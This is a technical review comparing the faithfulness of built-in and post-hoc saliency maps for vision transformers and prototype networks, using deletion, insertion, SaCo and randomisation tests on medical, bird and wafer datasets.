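| Gradient-weighted rollout | 22.4 | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.196 | 1.000 |
| RISE, 128 masks | 45.6 | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.089 | 0.011 | 1.000 |
| Occlusion | 81.4 | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.602 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Integrated Gradients, 32 steps | 623.4 | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.220 | 0.036 | 0.990 |

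### Slower maps were not reliably better, and the built-in map was not the best

Attention rollout took 1.4 milliseconds longer than the built-in map and beat it on deletion, insertion and SaCo. The random-order baseline had a deletion AUC of 0.376. The built-in map lowered this by 0.037, and rollout lowered it by 0.074, twice as much.

Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout each need one forward and one backward pass, and their times differ by 1.3 milliseconds. Grad-CAM scored 0.188 on SaCo, and gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.470. Integrated Gradients took 28 times as long as gradient-weighted rollout and did worse on all three tests. RISE took more than four times as long as the built-in map and did worse on deletion and SaCo but better on insertion.

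Among the seven real methods, the rank correlation between time and a better deletion score is only 0.07, and between time and SaCo it is 0.21. For insertion it is 0.68, so slower methods tended to score higher, but seven methods are too few to distinguish this from chance. Gradient-weighted rollout also came first on insertion, though it took only a middling amount of time.

The built-in map did slightly worse than random scores on insertion, which restores the most important patches first (0.364 against 0.376). Angelakis reasonably takes this as a reason not to rely on a single test, and he reports that the map beat random scores on deletion, SaCo, comprehensiveness and sufficiency error. Grad-CAM had the same insertion score as the built-in map and nearly the same results on the other removal tests, probably because both methods score the tokens near the end of the network.

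Angelakis states plainly that the built-in map, though fast and easy to deploy, is not the most faithful one he tested. These results are more credible because he had little reason to make his own design look bad.

Two maps can also get the same score while ranking the patches of an image very differently. Rollout and occlusion both have a deletion AUC of 0.302, but the average correlation between their rankings is 0.047, which is close to zero. In one retinal scan shown by Angelakis, the gradient and occlusion maps concentrate on a narrow region in the lower part of the image, while the built-in map and Grad-CAM are more spread out. The datasets contain no outlines of the diseased areas, so the maps can't be checked against them. Even a faithful map needn't highlight a diseased area in this scan, because the classifier got it wrong.

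### What the times measure

Integrated Gradients took nearly eight times as long as occlusion, even though it needed only 64 passes and occlusion needed 196. This is probably because occlusion ran in batches, as RISE must have, while Integrated Gradients seems to have run its steps one at a time.

Another program could easily reverse this order. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, does the opposite by default, according to its *FAQ*. It processes occluded copies one at a time but runs all the steps of Integrated Gradients together. Running the steps together is faster if the machine has enough memory, and users who run out can split them into smaller batches. In Angelakis's set-up, RISE needed about 0.36 milliseconds per masked copy. If the steps of Integrated Gradients had run at that rate, and a backward pass took twice as long as a forward one, a rough estimate for the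 whole map is 34 milliseconds, which is less time than RISE took.

So the long times in the table mostly reflect the implementation. The short times are more informative because the built-in map, the two kinds of rollout and Grad-CAM each need at most one forward and one backward pass, which leaves nothing to batch for a single image. Batching therefore doesn't affect the comparison between the built-in map and rollout.

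### How firm the differences are

The comparison of methods gives averages without error bars or significance tests, so it doesn't show whether rollout's lead over the built-in map is significant. Angelakis ran paired tests on the 70 models, but these compared two ways of training qZACH-ViT, with the built-in map used for both. Three of the ten measures differed significantly after correction for multiple testing: sufficiency error and two measures of stability under noise.

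The training tests give a rough idea of which gaps are too small to matter. The two versions differed by 0.008 on SaCo, with a p-value of 0.82, so a difference of this size would be common even if the training had no effect. Integrated Gradients leads the built-in map on SaCo by 0.013, so the two are best treated as tied. On deletion, the two versions differed by 0.004, which was also not significant. Rollout's lead of 0.037 is about nine times as large and is unlikely to be chance. The averages combine all seven datasets, though, so the built-in map could still do better than Rollout on one of them.

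Training also changed the built-in map's scores. With ordinary training, its deletion AUC was 0.352 and its insertion AUC was 0.375, against 0.339 and 0.364 in the version used for the comparison. These are different models, and a model that loses confidence sooner lowers both scores for any map, so the differences don't show that the comparison version's steadier map is better at deletion and worse at insertion.

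RISE was run with only 128 masks, compared with the 4,000 and 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues used, so its map was probably very noisy. Its low scores are evidence against RISE with so few masks, but they are weak evidence about how it performs at its usual settings.

Occlusion has an advantage in two columns. As Angelakis points out, its correlation of 1 with occlusion compares the method with itself. SaCo removes one group of patches at a time, as occlusion does, so occlusion's lead there is expected. More surprisingly, gradient-weighted rollout beat occlusion on both deletion and insertion, even though it removes no patches. Patches interact, so the effects of removing them one at a time are an imperfect guide to the effect of removing them together.

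Random scores have an AUC of 0.376 for both deletion and insertion. This would be expected if both tests used the same fill value, because removing patches in a random order would then produce the same kinds of images as restoring them in a random order. If so, the methods were ranked using only one fill value. Picard and colleagues found that the deletion ranking can change with the fill value, and Angelakis himself warns that both tests may use images unlike the training data.

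### The classifiers were weak

The version of qZACH-ViT used in the comparison had a macro-F1 of 0.274 on the retinal scans. Random guessing among four equally common classes would give about 0.25. The model did better on the other tasks with more than two classes, scoring from 0.345 on skin lesions to 0.733 on blood cells. For the two-class tasks, Angelakis used a different measure, on which random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.620 on breast ultrasound and 0.745 on chest X-rays.

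The small training sets are probably the main reason. In *MedMamba* (2024), a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, classified 76.3% of the same kind of retinal scans correctly after training on the full dataset, and one of the paper's own models reached 92.9%. Accuracy and macro-F1 are different measures, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the difference in measures.

Poor classifier performance doesn't invalidate the comparison, since an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a bad classifier, but it does make the results harder to apply to classifiers that anyone would want to use. A model that can barely distinguish two diseases may not rely strongly on any part of the image, in which case even the best possible map would do little better than a random one.

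Wu and colleagues measured SaCo on three stronger vision transformers trained on ordinary photographs, also with ten groups of pixels. Grad-CAM scored 0.114, Integrated Gradients 0.165, attention rollout 0.245 and the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues 0.456. The order was the same in Angelakis's experiment, where the four scored 0.188, 0.220, 0.304 and 0.470. With five groups, Grad-CAM moved slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, but the gradient-weighted method stayed well ahead of the other three with five, ten or twenty groups. Its lead on SaCo is therefore unlikely to be limited to small medical models. None of Wu's transformers had a built-in map, so these results don't help to rank qZACH-ViT's built-in map against the other methods.

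### What happened after randomising the parameters

Angelakis also replaced all the learned parameters with random ones and compared the maps before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this check to catch maps that would look much the same for an untrained network. He used four images per dataset, or 28 for each method:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches | JS divergence |
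|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

JS divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are and is 0 when they are identical. Two unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation near 0 and about 10% of their top patches in common.

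The built-in map seems to fail and pass at once. A cosine similarity of 0.963 suggests that it hardly changed, yet the order of the patches has nothing left of the original. Both can be true, because cosine similarity compares whole scores, including the part that all the patches have in common:

cos(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σᵢ pᵢ² × √Σᵢ qᵢ²)

Here p and q are the maps before and after randomisation. Suppose a map of four patches has the scores 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and randomisation changes them to 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28. The ranking is completely reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. The sum of the products is 0.248 and each sum of squares is 0.252, so the cosine similarity is 0.984.

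Any two fairly flat maps with positive scores will have a high cosine similarity. If their scores are unrelated and typically differ from their average by a fraction v of that average, the similarity is about 1/(1 + v²). A value of 0.963 corresponds to v = 0.2, or differences of about 20%. Unrelated maps therefore have no fixed cosine similarity. Even two independent maps with scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would reach about 0.75.

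The results are very different for maps that select only a small part of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computes masks meant to keep only the pixels that preserve a network's output, and their average cosine similarity after full randomisation was 0.357. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation for the same check, which suits flat maps better.

The built-in map depends heavily on what the model learned, as measured by both ranking and overlap. The negative sign doesn't strengthen this result, since a reversed order would be as predictable as a preserved one, and an average of −0.163 over 28 images may mean very little. Attention rollout looks worse here than on the removal tests. About 26% of its top patches stayed the same when the model's parameters were randomized, the highest share of the six methods, so part of its map seems to come from the image and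 the architecture.

In Angelakis's results, Integrated Gradients was the most parameter-sensitive method on only two of the four measures, cosine similarity and JS divergence. He says it was the most sensitive on all four, but its top patches overlapped by 22.5%, more than those of any method except rollout, and four methods had a lower rank correlation.

Adebayo and colleagues had already found that the result for Integrated Gradients depends on the measure. The map's ranking stayed similar after randomisation if they ignored the signs of its scores, but if they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

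### Should the best scores count for less?

Gradient-weighted rollout had the best deletion and insertion scores, but the cosine similarity between its maps before and after randomisation rounds to 1.000. Angelakis says he is therefore cautious about its strong results and those of RISE. If a method really produced the same map for a trained and an untrained network, good deletion and insertion scores would suggest a fault in the tests.

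However, the ranking changed, with a correlation of −0.130 and an overlap of 0.141, both closer to chance than rollout's. The nearly perfect cosine similarity despite the lost ranking suggests an extremely flat map, whose scores typically differ from their average by about 2% or less.

The formula probably explains this. Gradient-weighted rollout starts from the identity matrix and adds the weighted attention to it. In a model with a class token, the identity matrix adds nothing to the patches' scores in the class token's row. Angelakis averages over all the rows, so if his version keeps the identity matrix, every patch gets the same constant, and the class-specific evidence appears as small differences on top of it. RISE has a similar problem, because all its scores include the average class score over the masks.

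A shared constant has no effect on the removal tests, because deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches, and SaCo uses only the differences between groups of equal size. So the flatness doesn't explain the high scores of gradient-weighted rollout, and the caution applies better to the cosine similarity.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a further reason not to rate the method lower. They found that Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that changes little under randomisation, clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients when they hid parts of the image.

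The flatness does matter for the noise test, because maps this flat would have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if the noise had shuffled every patch. The 1.000 that gradient-weighted rollout and RISE scored after slight changes to the image is therefore weak evidence of stability. Random scores also got 1.000, presumably because the program gave both copies of the image the same random map. Only a rank correlation could show whether gradient-weighted rollout keeps its ranking when the image changes slightly.

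## Why can evidence that adds up exactly to the score still rank the image wrongly?

The patch scores of qZACH-ViT average exactly to the logit, and the model uses them to make its prediction. Attention rollout does not depend on the class or reproduce the logit, yet it did better on the removal tests. Many researchers would have expected the opposite, because they consider an explanation taken from the model's own arithmetic faithful by construction.

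### The case for faithfulness by construction

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched everything the original model computes would be the original model, and nobody would need both. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases those are.

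Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can be misleading. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and a judge who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. One that Rudin describes consists of three if-then rules about age and past crimes.

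Rudin's argument is hard to answer for a list of three rules, but it is weaker for image classifiers, because only their last step is simple enough to read. A map of 196 patch scores leaves out all the computation that turned the pixels into tokens, so by her reasoning it can't be completely faithful to the model. She accepts that models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

Developers can be wrong about which parts of their own model matter, so Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that somebody verify such claims is reasonable even when the explanation is part of the model. In *GRAPE*, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) describe a chest X-ray classifier with a graph of findings that tend to occur together, which they added to improve the diagnosis. They report that in the version they evaluated, the graph has no effect on the trained model's output. It would therefore be wrong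 to present the graph as the reason for a diagnosis, even though it is built into the model.

The patch scores of qZACH-ViT do affect the prediction, but the score at a position need not come from the image at that position.

### An exact sum that ranks the wrong patch first

Suppose an image has two patches with the values 4 and 1. An attention layer mixes them before the model reads any evidence. The first token takes 0.1 of its content from patch 1 and 0.9 from patch 2, and the second token does the reverse:

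token 1 = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

token 2 = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7

The logit is the average of the two tokens, 2.5.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the image | 4 | 1 |
| Token at that position | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Contribution to the logit | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Drop in the logit when the patch is set to zero | 2 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to exactly 2.5, and the map ranks patch 2 first. But setting patch 1 to zero lowers the logit by 2, while setting patch 2 to zero lowers it by only 0.5. Most of the evidence at the second position came from patch 1. On a deletion test, this map would do worse than a random one. Removing the patches in the map's order gives an area under the logit curve of 1.625, compared with 0.875 for the right order and an average of 1.25 for a random order.

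The map gives the tokens' contributions correctly. Deleting token 2 after the mixing would lower the logit by exactly 1.85. The mistake is to draw that number over patch 2 of the image, as though the token still contained only information from that patch.

A second classifier could skip the mixing and average the two patch values. Its logit would also be (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and with these attention weights the two classifiers agree on every image. The second one's contributions are 2 and 0.5, so its map ranks the patches in the opposite order. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under that assumption, a method that explains these two classifiers differently is unfaithful. A defender of built-in maps can reject the assumption, since the two classifiers perform different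 calculations. That is a fair reply if the user wants to know where the evidence is inside the network, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which part of the picture mattered.

The example leaves out several things, including the residual connection found in most transformers. If this connection makes each new token half its old content and half the mixture, the tokens are 2.65 and 2.35. The map then correctly ranks patch 1 first but makes the patches look almost equally important, even though removing patch 1 still has four times the effect of removing patch 2. So mixing can distort the sizes without reversing the order.

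Real attention weights also depend on the image, so they change when a patch is removed. If the software drops a patch's token entirely instead of setting its value to zero, the remaining token can attend only to itself. The logit then falls from 2.5 to 1 without patch 1 and rises to 4 without patch 2. Patch 2 now counts against the class because its presence diluted the evidence from patch 1. The exact sum still ranks the wrong patch first, but the effects of removal are no longer 2 and 0.5 and could not be predicted from any fixed set of weights.

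qZACH-ViT also reads its scores after attention has mixed the tokens, so the same fault may help to explain why the built-in map agreed so little with occlusion in Angelakis's experiment. B-cos networks avoid this particular mistake by tracing the contributions back through the mixing to the pixels.

### Where a prototype network points

Convolutional networks have no attention, but they can misplace evidence in a similar way. The clearest examples are prototype networks, which Rudin uses to show that image classifiers can be interpretable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first widely used one, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

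ProtoPNet classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. A convolutional network turns the 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with each stored prototype, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes per species.
3. It converts the squared distance d² between the two lists into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
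4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest similarity in the grid.
5. The logit for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to a real photograph. A squared distance of 1 from a prototype gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For one picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype. Chen and colleagues contrast their explanations with post-hoc ones because the network uses theirs to classify.

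The network uses the similarity scores to classify the image, but it doesn't use the box that the explanation shows on the photograph. To draw the box, Chen and colleagues' software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and puts the smallest possible rectangle around the highest values, which for the prototypes are the top 5% of pixels. This method assumes that a cell in the upper right of the grid describes only the upper right of the photograph.

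In a deep network, a cell's value usually depends on a much larger area of the image than the 32 by 32 pixels the cell covers. This area is called the receptive field. If each convolutional layer reads a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, a value depends on 5 by 5 pixels after two layers and 21 by 21 after ten, and layers that shrink the grid widen the area faster.

*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. All three could be true of a network whose "head" cell got most of its content from the branch behind the bird.

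Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether an image's similarity to a prototype depends only on the pixels inside the box. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They then used gradients to change only the pixels outside the box in ways that would lower the similarity as much as possible. In one of their examples the similarity dropped by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different place.

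Of the four prototype networks compared, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except the movement of the box. TesNet, which scores similarity by projecting a cell onto the prototype instead of measuring distance, was the least vulnerable. Using an underlying convolutional network with a narrower receptive field also improved the results for ProtoPNet and TesNet.

The main weakness of this test is that it searches for the most damaging change, so a large drop shows that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that JPEG compression artefacts, which occur without anyone designing them, could also mislead ProtoPNet. Their result also points to a separate problem. Two cells can have similar lists of numbers even though the corresponding parts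 of the photographs don't look alike to a person, so a box in the right place can still come with a misleading comparison.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to remove the fault through training. They passed each training image through the network twice, once complete and once with everything outside a prototype's active region hidden, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. Combined with random masking of the training images, this made all four networks less vulnerable. The second pass increased training time by about 40%.

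Checking whether the map falls on the object can't replace such tests. On chest X-rays of tuberculosis patients, the highest point of the prototype map in Khanbayov and colleagues' classifier fell inside the box doctors had drawn around the lesion only about 12% of the time. This may be because the map misrepresented what the classifier used, or because the classifier relied on something other than the lesion.

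### Keeping the evidence where it came from

A more direct solution is to prevent the mixing. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets (2019) classify an image from small patches, and the score for each patch can't depend on pixels outside a fixed window. In the two-patch example, this would give contributions of 2 and 0.5, which match the effects of removal. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets worked surprisingly well on ImageNet.

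Such a network can't use relationships between distant parts. If the two lobes of a blood cell's nucleus never appear in the same window, no sum of separate scores can reproduce the classifier that recognises the cell only when both lobes are visible. The class score must be 0 when only one lobe is visible, so neither lobe can contribute anything, and the total is still 0 when both are visible. Narrow windows can also reduce accuracy on easier tasks. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) notes that a receptive field that is too small or too large can harm performance, and looks for a "Goldilocks" range that keeps the parts recognisable without losing accuracy.

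*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) handles these relationships by giving pairs of parts their own scores. Its classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into up to six parts, such as a bird's head or wing, without part labels. A vision transformer processes each part without tokens from the others. Parts can exchange information only in the last few layers and only in pairs, of which six parts make 15. The result of each exchange counts as that pair's evidence and leaves the single parts' scores unchanged. The logit is the exact sum of the part and pair scores. In the blood cell example, the whole score would correctly belong to the pair of lobes.

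They first checked how much existing classifiers depend on mixing, by making each one process its explained regions in isolation. They also measured conflation, the share of the evidence credited to a region that changes when everything else in the image is removed. In the two-patch example, conflation is 90%. These are the results for photographs of birds, with the mean colour as the fill value:

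| Classifier | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, isolated (%) | Accuracy, isolated and retrained (%) | Conflation (%) | Rank correlation with effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 0.34 |
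| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 0.23 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 (with full attention) | – | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.94 |

Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the prototype and part-based classifiers depend heavily on evidence that their explanations don't show. The drop in accuracy without retraining probably overstates this dependence, because an isolated region is unlike anything these networks saw in training. PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell by 33 points before retraining but by only 3.7 points after it, so it could do nearly as well without the mixing. Conflation is better evidence about the original networks. For ProtoPNet, it stayed between 47% and 52% whether the fill was the mean colour, a blur or noise. It varied more for PDiscoFormer, from 43% with the mean colour to 21% with a blur.

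The last column reports the part-removal test. For 200 bird photographs, Tomczyk and colleagues compared the contribution that each classifier assigned to a part with the effect of removing that part. IsoPartFormer's rank correlation was 0.94, and no other classifier exceeded 0.34. They also removed and restored the parts in order of their contributions and measured the gain over a random order. IsoPartFormer gained 15.7 points on deletion and 16.7 on insertion. PDiscoFormer had the next-best results, with 12.0 and 10.4.

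A swap test gave similar results. When one part of a bird was replaced with the same part from another species, the new part's evidence pointed to the donor species in 57 to 80% of cases on the fine-grained datasets, and to the original species in at most 0.5%. The other parts' scores changed by no more than 0.044. The parts aren't fully isolated, because the model multiplies each part's score by that part's share of the object's area and assigns patches to parts before separating them. The swap test suggests these influences are small.

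Mixing doesn't explain all of the low correlations. Sum-of-Parts also processes groups of patches separately and has almost no conflation, yet its correlation was the lowest of all. Among the six older classifiers, those with more conflation tended to have higher correlations, but they also differ in design, size and choice of regions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of mixing.

The isolation reduces accuracy modestly. On birds, aircraft and cars, IsoPartFormer was 0.7 to 3.2 points less accurate than the same model with full attention. ProtoPNet originally lost a similar amount, at most 3.5 points on birds compared with ordinary networks. IsoPartFormer was still more accurate than all six older classifiers on birds and aircraft, but the best of them beat it on cars and on several collections of everyday objects. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute part of the gap on everyday objects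 to cropping out the background, which can help identify an object, as the sea helps identify a ship.

The most informative comparison kept the model and its parts the same and changed only the attention. With full attention and no fine-tuning, the rank correlation between the parts' contributions and the effects of removing them was 0.53. Isolating the parts raised it to 0.85 and lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 89.2%. Fine-tuning the finished model with the parts isolated raised the correlation to 0.90 in this comparison, but the same fine-tuning with full attention lowered it from 0.53 to 0.31, because it made the tokens depend more on the rest of the image.

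The scores added up exactly to the logit in all of these versions. Tomczyk and colleagues point out that any classifier with a linear last layer has this property. An exact sum guarantees that the scores accurately describe the last step, in which the model combines them into a logit. How well the scores reflect the pixels beneath them depends on all the earlier layers and has to be tested.

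## Do comparisons on other models and data agree?

Angelakis found that the built-in map of qZACH-ViT was quick to compute but not the most faithful, and that slower methods weren't reliably better. Those results come from one small classifier with low accuracy. Four other groups published comparisons in 2026 that help to check them. One includes a built-in map, and the other three compare only post-hoc methods. Those three help to show whether the slower methods are worth the extra computation and whether reading a map from the model's own attention makes it better.

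### A built-in map against a smoothed version of itself

Wróbel and colleagues compared the built-in maps of two B-cos vision transformers with four post-hoc methods, including their own, DAVE. DAVE starts from the same kind of matrix as the B-cos explanation, but averages it over many altered copies of the image:

1. Copy the image, flip it left to right half the time, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its size and add noise.
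2. Run the copy forward and backward through the network, treating the attention weights and similar quantities as fixed, to get a weight for each pixel.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the weights.
4. Repeat this 50 times, average the weights and multiply them by the original image.

This takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, whereas the built-in map takes one of each.

Two tests measured localisation. The grid test arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for one class fell in its own quarter. A uniform map would score 25%. The box test measured how much of the positive evidence fell inside the box around the labelled object. The second network in the table has convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

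| Map | Grid, B-cos transformer (%) | Grid, with convolutional layers (%) | Box, B-cos transformer (%) | Box, with convolutional layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.7 | 55.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.0 | 57.7 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.3 | 61.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Built-in | 79.7 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| DAVE | 84.0 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

The built-in map scored 22 and 30 points higher than Integrated Gradients on the grids and needed far fewer passes. DAVE scored 0.8 to 9.1 points higher than that built-in map. Angelakis's built-in map had no such advantage over Integrated Gradients, so built-in maps of different designs shouldn't be treated as one group.

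DAVE's lead comes from averaging over altered copies of the image, so it is not clear evidence that post-hoc explanation is better. With a single unaltered copy, DAVE would give essentially the same map as the B-cos network. Averaging also means that the contributions no longer add up exactly to the output. For example, the B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has the matrix row (0.6, 0) and an output of 1.8. If noise changes the input to (4, 3), the row becomes (0.8, 0). The average row is (0.7, 0), and multiplying it by the original input gives 2.1 instead of 1.8.

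Both tests also measure where a map places the evidence, which is not the same as faithfulness. The grid test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because a picture of a different class in another quarter should provide little evidence for the class in question. But a transformer can mix information between quarters, so a faithful map might place some evidence in the wrong one.

Wróbel and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the least important pixels first, so a higher AUC is better. DAVE had the flattest curves, but the curves in their main comparison are for two ordinary vision transformers, so they don't show whether DAVE or the built-in map is more faithful on a B-cos network.

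More passes didn't always give better localisation on ordinary transformers either. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 relevance method uses a small, fixed number of passes. On ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, it put 80.8% of its evidence inside the box, compared with 78.6% for DAVE and 58.5% for Integrated Gradients. On the grids, however, DAVE scored higher than Chefer's method, 60.2% to 55.0%.

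### When the network changes along with the explanation

Earlier benchmarks had already compared built-in and post-hoc explanations. In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds from which a researcher can remove a wing or a beak without leaving a hole in the picture. In 2024, they tested 23 attribution methods on photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* and reported that intrinsically explainable models did better than standard ones.

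That result favours built-in explanations, but it compares different networks. If a B-cos network with its own map does better than a standard network with a post-hoc map, the cause could be the map or the network, because a network that relies on a few compact regions is easier to explain by any method than one that spreads its evidence over the whole image. The result is useful for choosing a network and map together, but not for deciding which map to trust for an existing classifier.

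The main comparison in Jia and colleagues' audit of explanations for industrial inspection has the same problem. The team trained three models of each of four network designs to sort maps of silicon wafers into nine classes of defect pattern, including "no defect". The maps are 64 by 64 images showing which chips passed and which failed. The team tested the explanations on 594 images per design.

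They explained ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, with attention rollout and the other three models with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the network's last grid of features, weights each feature by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted features up and drops negative values. Of these three models, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional, while Swin-Tiny is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and, like a convolutional network, shrinks its grid in stages.

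ViT-Tiny with rollout had a deletion AUC of 0.211 (lower is better). The other three pairs had 0.432 (Swin-Tiny), 0.495 (ResNet18) and 0.525 (DenseNet121). ViT-Tiny with rollout also had the lowest AUC in eight of the nine classes. It was lowest again on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, so the result isn't just due to ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy.

Jia and colleagues explain the lead with their native-readout hypothesis, which says that a map's faithfulness is limited by how far the method's calculation is from the way the model reaches its decision. Rollout is close by this standard because it reads attention directly, and Grad-CAM is further away because it uses gradients. They also count coarse maps as more distant than fine ones.

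The random maps in their supplement suggest a simpler interpretation. These figures come from one model per design and 198 images. The network's own method is rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other networks.

| Network | Own method, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Own method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
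| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM did about as well as random on ResNet18, slightly worse than random on DenseNet121 and slightly better on Swin-Tiny. Rollout therefore beat maps that contained almost no information. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect.

The coarse grid is probably a large part of the reason. By its last stage, Swin-Tiny has reduced a 64 by 64 image to a two-by-two grid, so Grad-CAM ranks the whole wafer using only four values, while rollout ranks 256 patches. Standard versions of the two convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor as Swin-Tiny. Larger images give Grad-CAM a finer grid, so its failure here is weak evidence against it elsewhere.

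These maps also show why stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness. A map that doesn't highlight the defect may change little when the defect moves. DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps were more stable than the rollout maps under small rotations, shifts and noise, with an average cosine similarity of 0.891 compared with 0.845.

### Several explanations of one wafer classifier

Comparing explanations on the same architecture, ViT-Tiny, is a fairer test. Full rollout had a deletion AUC of 0.221 on one model and averaged 0.211 over three. Class-token attention from the last layer alone averaged 0.367. Both maps come from attention in the same models, so this is good evidence that following attention through all twelve layers helped on these images. Abnar and Zuidema's results on a small text model agree.

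Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, no better than the random order, which scored 0.480. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that reading attention directly works better than using gradients. They attribute about 42% of rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to reading attention directly and about 52% to using many layers, though they warn that the split is approximate.

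That control may have a technical fault. A plain vision transformer predicts from the class token, so the patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the class score. Their gradients are zero, and Grad-CAM applied there gives a blank map. Nishankar and colleagues describe this problem and avoid it by applying Grad-CAM at the start of the last block. Jia and colleagues applied it to the last layer and show an example of a blank map. If most of their maps were blank, the score of 0.492 measures an arbitrary order and provides little evidence about gradients.

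RISE with 4,000 masks did far better than rollout on ViT-Tiny. Its deletion AUC was 0.093, compared with 0.221 for rollout, and its insertion AUC was 0.818, compared with 0.689. It also beat Grad-CAM by a wide margin on the other three networks. On every network, RISE's deletion AUC was about 0.4 below that of a random order. So all four networks respond strongly to particular parts of the wafer, and the Grad-CAM pairs scored poorly because of the maps.

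RISE uses nothing from inside the model, yet it did best on all four networks. This is a serious problem for the broad idea that a map does better when it comes from the model's own operations. Jia and colleagues limit their hypothesis to which network-specific method suits which network. That is consistent with their definition, but it is a much smaller claim, and its main support is that rollout beat Grad-CAM maps that were no better than random. The built-in patch scores of qZACH-ViT are even closer to the prediction than rollout is, and they also did worse than a more distant method.

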